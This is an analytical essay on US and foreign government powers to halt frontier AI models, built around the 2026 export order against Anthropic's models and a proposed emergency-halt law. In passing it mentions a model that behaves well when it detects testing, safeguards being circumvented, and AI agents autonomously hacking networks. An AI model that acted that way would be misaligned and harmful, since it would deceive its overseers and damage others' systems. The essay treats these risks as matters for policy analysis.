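Officials cited national security to justify internment, the FBI's secret programme and atomic secrecy. Officials gave the same reason for the strongest power the US government has used over a **frontier model**, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, to stop giving foreigners access to its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 30 June.

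Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), members had not agreed by 4 December on what such a law should contain. Federal officials therefore rely on a 2018 export statute, an executive order and a voluntary agreement with company heads. The binding rules written specifically for frontier models come from a few American states and the European Union.

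### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts reports that security researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. Within about a day, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

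The department did not publish the letter, but reporters saw copies. Lutnick required a licence before any foreign citizen anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

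He relied on two powers, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security, at first simply by telling a company that it needs a licence. A separate regulation allows the same kind of notice when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. Exporters call the notice an "is-informed" letter. Commerce has often sent these letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but it had never used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

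Reuters reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right if he named the risk that the regulation required him to find but gave no facts to support it.

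Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Mayer Brown criticizes the legal reasoning but thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding about foreign intelligence services some factual basis.

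The legal basis was weaker. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software over the internet is not an export unless the software itself changes hands. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought it had none. The military intelligence regulation also names particular countries, so it is hard to see how it could justify a ban covering a Canadian customer or a French engineer in California.

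### What recourse Anthropic had

In 1943, a wholesaler who objected to a beef price could read the administrator's reasons, file a protest and take it to a court set up to hear such protests. In 2026, Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or bring a lawsuit it would probably lose.

The 2018 Act exempts almost everything done under it from the main protections of the Administrative Procedure Act. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* removes the sections on notice and comment, formal hearings and court review. People can still request documents under section 552, the Freedom of Information Act. A company also keeps its right to a hearing if the department wants to fine it, but not if it complies.

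A company can still claim that the Commerce Department acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its powers, but this offers little. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), Judge Gregory Katsas repeated an earlier court's comparison of such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Commerce had cut off American exports to a spinning mill in Xinjiang because it believed the mill used forced labour. The mill argued that the clause on blacklisting foreign companies mentioned aims such as stopping terrorism and the spread of weapons, but not human rights. The federal appeals court in Washington replied that another clause allowed "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute, and that nothing prohibited the listing. To win, a challenger has to show that officials broke a specific limit that is "clear and mandatory". Judges also defer to the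 government on foreign policy and security.

A judge might conclude that typing a question into a model on an American server is not an export. Since *Loper Bright*, that conclusion would normally decide the case, because judges interpret statutes for themselves. But *Loper Bright* interprets the Administrative Procedure Act, and the export statute is exempt from that Act's review provisions. To strike down the order under Katsas's test, the judge would have to find a clause that forbids the department to control remote access, and there is no obvious one. The order could therefore survive even if the judge thought it rested on a misreading of the statute. Katsas acknowledged that this test favours the government even more than *Chevron* did.

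A challenger's best argument may be procedural. The department controls emerging technologies that officials have "identified" through an interagency process, which must include a notice and comment period (statute text on FindLaw). The department can impose interim controls by informing a company, but that clause appears to cover only technologies already identified. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. No court has ruled on whether one was required.

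Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued over the controls on 23 June. It dropped the case after the department lifted them, according to the title of a Law360 article quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An order that lasts 18 days is likely to end before a judge can decide whether it was lawful, and the department can then issue another on the same legal theory.

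Congress responded more quickly. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other companies' models could do the same things and who could decide to restore access. On their own they could not make him answer, because only a committee can issue a subpoena. The statute requires the department to report to several committees at least every 180 days on its controls over emerging technologies, which gives members some information but no power to reverse a decision.

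The order ended through negotiation. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 and noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The administration lifted the remaining controls four days later. In *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Fox Business could not establish what had changed officials' minds.

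### The Pentagon's blacklist

In another dispute between Anthropic and the government, courts could examine the facts. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

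In April one court refused to pause the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. It weighed the company's financial losses against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But in a separate case in San Francisco, the government had to hand over the record behind its decision. Judge Rita Lin wrote, "The record is slim," in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In late August she ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

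The check took six months, which is slow for a company losing customers but very fast compared with *Korematsu*. Anthropic could probably have made a constitutional claim against the export order too, because courts usually hear such claims even when Congress has barred ordinary review. But it would have had to prove that officials were punishing it, and they could have cited the reported hacking risk as their reason for the order.

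### A framework nobody outside can read

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which seemed to promise a gentler approach. It asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A group led by the National Security Agency had to write the details (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Developers and officials choose "trusted partners", organisations that can use a model early.

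Officials finished the White House framework for testing AI models by the start of August and told a handful of companies that the government would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The framework leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

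Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. A White House spokesperson defended the secrecy by arguing that the government need not publicise material just because it is unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

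The government first released 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought revealed very little. On 30 October it refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the government's list of what it withheld, which came to 60 pages:

- The framework itself runs to seven pages and is dated 31 July.
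- Another 28 records are messages to AI companies about which partners could have early access. The first is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework existed.
- The last is a draft of an executive order from 24 May, which the government gave as its record of the framework's legal authority.

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and reveal companies' confidential customer lists. Both are plausible reasons to withhold some of the pages. Disclosing test questions would help a developer prepare its model to pass, and details of hacking tests might help attackers. The case for not telling a company what standard its model has to meet, or how to object if it fails, seems much weaker.

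The Freedom of Information Act is the most promising check on the framework because a judge can read the withheld pages in private and order their release. As of early November, no court had ruled on the government's reasons for withholding them. The Act can reveal what officials are doing, but it doesn't let anyone overturn their decision about a model.

### Is this licensing?

No law requires a developer to wait for government approval before releasing an AI model. A developer that finishes a model in December 2026 can offer officials early access, listen to their concerns and release it anyway. But the Commerce Department can send the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received that same afternoon, and the developer will have to withdraw the model while it looks for a court willing to hear the case. Most companies would rather wait for approval, as they would have to under a licensing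 system.

On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company did not think such a process should become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the administration cleared a general release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as proof that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. In it, Adam Conner worries that a president could secretly give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back the competitors of a company he had invested in.

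The centre is a liberal think tank that opposes Trump on most issues, but critics on the right agree with it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June, as did Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute.

Officials answer that the risk was real and that the government makes its own assessments. Kessler insisted that the order to Anthropic "wasn't based on a phone call". Officials can also point out that the department withdrew its controls within three weeks, and that a slower procedure would have left a hacking tool available while lawyers argued. Even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

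The defence is strongest for the first few days of an emergency, as it was for wartime price ceilings that took effect before sellers could object. But it doesn't explain why there was no way to object afterwards. Kessler also weakened the claim that participation is voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The system is probably best described as a voluntary programme backed by a threat. It has the main effect of a licence without the rules that usually come with one, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

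### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), the companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord has no penalty for breaking these promises and doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply.

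*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and talked of naming about ten people to watch over it. The accord is voluntary and gives officials no new power, so there is little for a court to review. Its weakness is that nobody can enforce it, although its authors wrote that it might make sense to put the steps into law later.

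### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the accord. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual audits by independent third parties.

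None of these laws requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the developers, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A judge therefore hears both sides before a company pays a penalty. This is a stronger check than the Interstate Commerce Commission faced after 1906, when its orders took effect unless a railroad went to court first.

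But the penalties are small. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of sales. A developer could treat such a fine as a licence fee, as food companies did with $50 fines, although it might care more about the bad publicity.

The federal government is the most powerful outside body that could stop the states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an order discouraging state AI laws that conflict with his lighter approach to regulation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The Justice Department set up a task force the following month to challenge such laws in court. By May 2026 other parts of the plan had stalled, including the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws, according to National Law Review. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so he needs a judge or Congress to agree with him.

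### The European Union and Britain

The European Commission has the widest powers over frontier models that any legislature has expressly granted. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had to document them since August 2025. Suppliers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models already on sale before August 2025 comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, chiefly its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the 2026 enforcement date.

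The European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on an AI model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that is up to $600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the company its preliminary findings and let it reply.

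A company can then challenge the decision before the EU's General Court, normally within two months, and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend an order to withdraw a model, so the company has to ask the court separately for a suspension. To remove Fable 5 from the market, the Commission would have had to give reasons that a court could examine. But EU judges usually take years over large competition cases, so a company might win long after its customers have moved to another model.

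Britain gave its AI Security Institute expertise but no legal power. The institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, sits inside a government department and tests models with their developers' agreement. Anthropic says the institute spent weeks helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But it can't demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anybody. Ministers answer to Parliament for the institute, which is a sufficient check on a body that can only give advice.

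| Power | Can it force a company to act? | Who outside can reverse a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| US export control letters | Yes, at once | Courts, but only for extreme errors |
| US pre-release framework | Not formally | Nobody, and its rules are secret |
| September accord | No | Nobody needs to |
| California and New York laws | Yes, through a court | State judges |
| EU AI Act | Yes | EU courts |
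| British AI Security Institute | No | Nobody needs to |

### Staff and money

The government bodies that know most about frontier models are small. Britain spent £100 million setting up the forerunner of its AI Security Institute, which now has more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office had a little over 125 people in 2025, but they covered research funding and other policy as well as general-purpose models. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2026 for the American equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

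The Commerce Department's export bureau has a much larger budget. It has asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, but that money also pays for policing exports of chips, machine tools and everything else with a military use. When a member of Congress pressed Kessler on whether his bureau had done its own analysis of Anthropic's models, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, who complained that officials had hired none of the experts the work requires and were running an "almost vibes-based system".

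CAISI's position is also insecure. In May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the centre test their models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the department removed the details from its website within a week, without explanation. Rasser points out that the Commerce Secretary can dismiss the centre's leaders at will and also signs the letters that its findings are supposed to justify. Rasser would give the leaders fixed terms by law, but since *Slaughter* Congress probably can't protect the head of an agency with powers like these from dismissal by the president.

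More staff would help CAISI judge whether a reported flaw is dangerous, and might have prevented or narrowed the June order. Staff alone wouldn't let a company see or contest the finding. A better-funded centre could make the export power harder to challenge, because judges defer more readily to officials who have done their own tests.

Britain has the opposite problem, since its institute could find a serious danger and be able only to tell ministers and the developer. The states have courts to check them, but their laws depend mostly on what developers choose to report. Of these governments, only the EU has both a regulator that can withdraw models and a court that can fully review how it uses that power. The Commission has had the power for four months, and for now its small staff may limit it more than the law does.

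## Designing an emergency power over AI models

The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic took effect within hours, which is the right speed for a real emergency, but no judge ruled on it before it ended. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls but "reserves the right to reevaluate". Suppose Congress wanted a law that kept this speed, added court review, and let officials halt a frontier model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Earlier regulators offer precedents for nearly every part of such a law, and reasons for caution about most parts.

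### Who signs, and on what evidence

The Commerce Secretary would sign the first order alone, just as a single administrator set wartime price ceilings, because a committee could take too long to act. Before signing, he would need a written opinion from the head of CAISI, the department's testing centre. He could overrule the opinion, but judges and Congress would see it. Any order lasting more than two weeks would need both officials' signatures.

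Since *Slaughter*, the president can probably fire either official for refusing to sign, but the opinion would already be on file. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, so it might go easy on AI companies as the Atomic Energy Commission did on reactor builders. The Secretary may also have money at stake. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the current Secretary's family influenced his decisions on chip exports, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The law should require a Secretary with a financial interest in AI companies to pass the decision to someone without one.

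To use the emergency power, officials would need a finding that a test could refute, unlike General DeWitt's case for internment, which no evidence could have refuted. They would show that the model had done something specific and dangerous, and that other testers could reproduce it. They would also explain how this behavior could soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and why blocking one kind of request would not be enough.

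How sure should they be? If *p* is the probability that the alarm is true, *H* the harm a halt would prevent and *C* the cost of the halt, stopping the model is worthwhile when

p × H > C

Suppose a halt costs the company and its customers $50 million a day and the disaster would cost $10 billion (both figures are invented). A 14-day halt costs $0.7 billion, so a 7 per cent chance of disaster justifies it. Extending the halt by 60 days costs another $3 billion, which requires a 30 per cent chance. Officials can therefore impose a two-week halt on fairly weak evidence, but they need much better evidence to extend it.

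The formula becomes dangerous when the feared harm is enormous. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, a probability of 0.07 per cent justifies the first halt, and a rumour could be enough to support that estimate. So the law would require a repeatable demonstration however bad the feared outcome. This leaves a gap, because a model might detect that it was being tested and behave well. Officials could not halt such a model until they had seen it misbehave.

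### Reasons, secrets and judges

The order would take effect when the company received it along with a short statement of what the model did, who tested it and what would get the order lifted. Officials would have to attach any evidence they knew of against the order, because officials left out evidence against their own case in *Korematsu* and in the Carter Page surveillance applications.

Some of the evidence would be secret. The judges and the company's security-cleared lawyers would see all of it, and the company would get an unclassified summary. American criminal courts have used summaries like this since the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. If officials refused to summarise a piece of evidence, the judges would ignore it. The government might then have to choose between exposing a spy and losing the order. That is a serious drawback, but without this rule the government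 could win any case by classifying its evidence.

The first order would expire after 14 days. The company could sue at once, and the court would have to hear the case by day 7 and rule by day 10. Unlike the wartime Emergency Court of Appeals, the court could suspend the order in the meantime. To continue after day 14, officials would need the court's approval for a second order of up to 60 days and for every renewal, with the burden of proof on the government.

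The power itself would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. That would let Congress fix the law, as it did with price control, but a lapse like the one in 1946 could cut off an order that was still needed. To reduce that risk, any order in force when the power expired would run to the end of its term.

Three judges of the federal district court in Washington, chosen by lot, would hear the case. The lottery is meant to avoid a bench of government allies like the Emergency Court's. Most judges chosen this way would know little about AI, so they would appoint two technical experts, as federal rules of evidence already allow. The court would struggle to find experts without ties to developers, because most people who know frontier models well have worked for a developer or own shares in one. The law would also provide a lawyer to argue against the government when a company preferred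 to make a deal, an idea borrowed from the 2015 reform of the surveillance court.

Much as in *Crowell*, the judges would decide for themselves whether the model did what officials alleged, because the power depends on that fact. They would accept any reasonable estimate of how much harm might follow. To check the factual claim, their experts could rerun the test overnight, an advantage no judge had in 1944.

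### What Congress, the public and users learn

The committees of Congress would receive the order and the testing centre's opinion within a day, with a secret annex if necessary. The public would learn the model's name, the restriction, the general kind of danger and the expiry date. An announcement might prompt hackers to look for the flaw, though a popular model's disappearance would be news anyway, and the notice need not describe how to exploit it.

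Users have the least say in an order. A hospital that relied on the model could ask to keep a particular use, and officials would have three days to answer. Few users could afford a lawyer, so trade associations could join the court case. The department's inspector general would collect complaints and publish a report on each order within 90 days, checking the stated facts against the files, as the Justice Department's inspector general did after the Page case. The president can dismiss the inspector general too, so this can't be the only check.

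The hardest choice is how much to compensate companies for mistaken orders. Full compensation, at $50 million a day, would make officials afraid to act, but with none, one mistake could ruin a small developer. As a compromise, the government could pay a company's legal costs when the company won its case, and cover its losses only if officials had hidden evidence.

### A true alarm and a false one

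Suppose a developer releases a model on a Monday. On Thursday a testing company reports that the model broke into a copy of a hospital's network and shut down the drug-dispensing system, without human help, in 9 of 10 attempts. The centre reproduces the result. On Friday, day 0, the Secretary orders the developer to switch off the model's ability to run programs but leaves its other functions on.

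The developer sues, arguing that real hospitals have better defences. By day 7 the court's experts have tested the attack on three real hospitals' configurations, and it works on two. The judges uphold the order on day 10 and approve a second one on day 14. On day 24 the developer offers a fix, and 300 further attacks all fail. An attack with a true success rate of about 1 per cent could still fail 300 times, and a determined attacker can try thousands of times, so the testers spend another week inventing new attacks. The Secretary lifts the order on day 31. The lawsuit has not reduced safety, because the restriction stayed in force throughout.

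Suppose a competitor tells the department that a model gives instructions for making a toxin. The centre has one afternoon to test the model and gets the same instructions. The Secretary halts the model for everyone. On day 2 the company shows that two rival models and a university textbook give the same instructions. The centre's head changes her opinion in writing on day 5, but the Secretary keeps the order in place. The judges hear the case on day 7 and suspend the order on day 8.

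On the earlier figures, this mistake has cost $400 million, and some customers won't return. Preventing one $10 billion disaster would justify 25 such mistakes. It would still be a bad deal for the companies, since they pay for the mistakes while everybody shares the benefit. An official who wanted to hurt a particular firm could also pass off a deliberate false alarm as an honest mistake. The inspector general's report, which would have to identify who raised the alarm, matters most when the alarm was false.

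### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The main bill in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, contains a similar power. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and uses the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

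The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding. He would first have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons. He could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, but each renewal would need a new finding. The table assumes that the developer asks for a hearing on the first day.

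| Day | The design above | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Order takes effect, company can sue | Provisional order takes effect, company can ask the department for a hearing |
| 1 | Congress and the public learn of it | |
| 3 | | Deadline for telling Congress |
| 10 | Judges rule | |
| 14 | Order ends unless judges approve another | Secretary must answer a request to lift the order, if the company made one on day 0 |
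| 30 | | Secretary must decide after the hearing |
| 37 | | Provisional order ends unless he issues a final one, which the company can take to court |
| 74 | Second order ends unless judges renew it | |
| 127 | | Final order ends unless he renews it |

The bill is a large improvement on the June letter in several ways. The Secretary would have to show the company everything he relied on and prove his case at the hearing. He would have to lift the order once the company met the stated conditions, and he could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. The section would also be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over an order issued any other way.

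An official could get around that last rule by citing foreign military intelligence, the reason Lutnick gave in his letter to Anthropic. A judge would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the real motive.

The limits on court review are the bill's weakest point. No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on a claim that the power itself was unconstitutional. In the false-alarm example, the Secretary could keep the model off for 37 days, at a cost of about $1.85 billion, and then let the order lapse without a judge ever considering whether he had been right. A department employee could run the hearing, and the Secretary would make the decision himself.

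A company could challenge a final order in the district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. But a company that defied the order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and it could not argue in the penalty case that the order was invalid. Albert Yakus was in the same position in 1944. The rule is harsher on a small cloud provider that helped a company with its model than on the company itself, if that company has a large legal department and can challenge the order before defying it.

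The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which barely narrows the term. Officials would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Individual orders expire, but the power itself has no end date. The emergency section gives users no way to object.

The bill also creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules through notice and comment and receive incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a fair point in its title. The bill first mentions the office in a list of definitions, which provides only that the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary about an emergency order but could ignore the advice.

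Developers would have to report some dangerous incidents that hurt nobody, such as losing control of a model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, objects that officials could see a lot but act only on large events. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. An intrusion like that might never threaten 50 lives. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. This seems right, since a food agency that could only close kitchens would close too many or ignore faulty refrigerators.

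The bill's text may change a good deal. Democrats take over the House in January, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The version she summarized on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, whereas the July version overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

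### Private verifiers or a government reviewer

An emergency order depends on somebody noticing the danger. The FRONTIER Act would give much of that job to private organisations licensed by the Under Secretary. Each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one as a verifier. The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary, according to Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

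The American AI Security Act, introduced in November by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their most powerful models for testing before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and a developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

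Congress has tried a deadline like this before. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless officials objected or extended the review. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, which restarted the review period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval. Such a deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but it protects the public only if reviewers are persistent and have time to read the applications.

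Supporters of private verification believe competition will keep verifiers quick and up to date. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the academic case in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the required outcomes, and companies would have to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which would compete to find better methods.

The history of steam boilers offers some support. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company inspected the boilers it insured, and it had to pay when one exploded. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would face much less risk, because although they could lose their licences, the bill would protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster. The historian John Burke drew a different lesson from steamboats in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). Congress passed a weak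 safety law in 1838, boilers kept exploding, and in 1852 Congress had to set up a proper federal inspection service.

A company that hires its own verifier may also look for a friendly one. An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives good evidence of this, although it concerned factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors whom factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their readings, the reports became more accurate and the factories cut their pollution. Congress could copy all three changes. Random assignment would be difficult with only two or three qualified verifiers, but payment from a common fund would still help.

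Critics on the right fear that rules like these protect the companies that already lead the market. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that one of them, OpenAI, supports mandatory audits. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a conservative newsletter article, compares the plan to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. It cites a 2025 Cato Institute study by Joshua Levine, who saw audits as a natural place for regulatory capture. There is precedent for this concern, since straight-whiskey distillers and Heinz both used food regulation against competitors.

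The newsletter concedes that small laboratories would not need a verifier. But they would still be subject to emergency orders, and they are the developers least likely to survive 37 days without court review. A guaranteed early hearing would help them more than an exemption from audits.

Consumer and safety groups worry that AI companies will have too much say. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and many of these groups signed a letter asking the Senate to let the government set binding standards (ARI 2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, each large developer would write its own safety framework, though the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for it.

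Scholars are similarly divided. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues suggested that licences might be justified for frontier models, as in industries such as aviation and drugs, where companies often need approval before they sell. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues responded to many such proposals in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023). They doubted that regulators could yet carry out licensing or audits well, partly because they lacked agreed standards and expertise, and warned that licensing could entrench large companies. The events of 2026 support each paper in part. The government did need a way to act quickly, but it lacked expertise when it acted, as Guha and colleagues had thought.

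The NSA has the cleared experts that private firms lack, but it is a poor choice of sole reviewer. It collects intelligence by breaking into foreign computers, so it would be judging the danger of hacking tools that it might want to use. A secretive agency would also write recommendations that decide whether a product reaches the market. If Congress chooses this plan, a company should be able to challenge those recommendations in the same court, and on the same ten-day schedule, as an emergency order.

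A 60-day review before release would also delay every model, including the safe ones. If a model leads its competitors for six months, the review uses up a third of that time. An emergency power causes no delay until officials use it. The strongest reason to accept the delay of a review is that some releases can't be undone.

### Where the old cases stop helping

The developer of a frontier model nearly always knows more about it than the government does. Railroads had the same advantage over the Interstate Commerce Commission. In a dispute over a halted model, the company has every reason to produce evidence that the model is safe, but no such reason to reveal a danger that officials have missed. A court hearing is therefore much better at correcting false alarms than at finding missed dangers. To find those, a legislature needs people inside the company, such as resident testers and employees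 whom the law protects when they report a problem.

Models also change within months, while the ordinary federal rulemaking process often takes more than a year. A rule that lists specific tests may be out of date before it takes effect, so rules should specify who tests models and what happens when one fails, and leave the choice of tests to people who can revise them. Expiry dates suit AI better than they suited price controls, because a finding about one model version may not hold for the next.

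An emergency order can also expire before a court rules on it. In 1911, in *Southern Pacific Terminal Co. v. ICC*, the Supreme Court decided a challenge to a commission order that had already expired, because such orders were "capable of repetition, yet evading review". A new law should state that courts can do the same for an AI order. A ruling after the order expired would bind the next Secretary, though it would not bring back lost customers.

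Secret evidence weakens newspapers and organised groups the most as checks on government, as the FBI's targets learned. Judges are less affected if they can read everything in private and someone present argues against the government. AI secrets may also stop being dangerous sooner than atomic ones. Details of a weakness in a model that nobody uses any more are mostly harmless after two years, so the law could require publication then, except for anything that would still help someone build a weapon.

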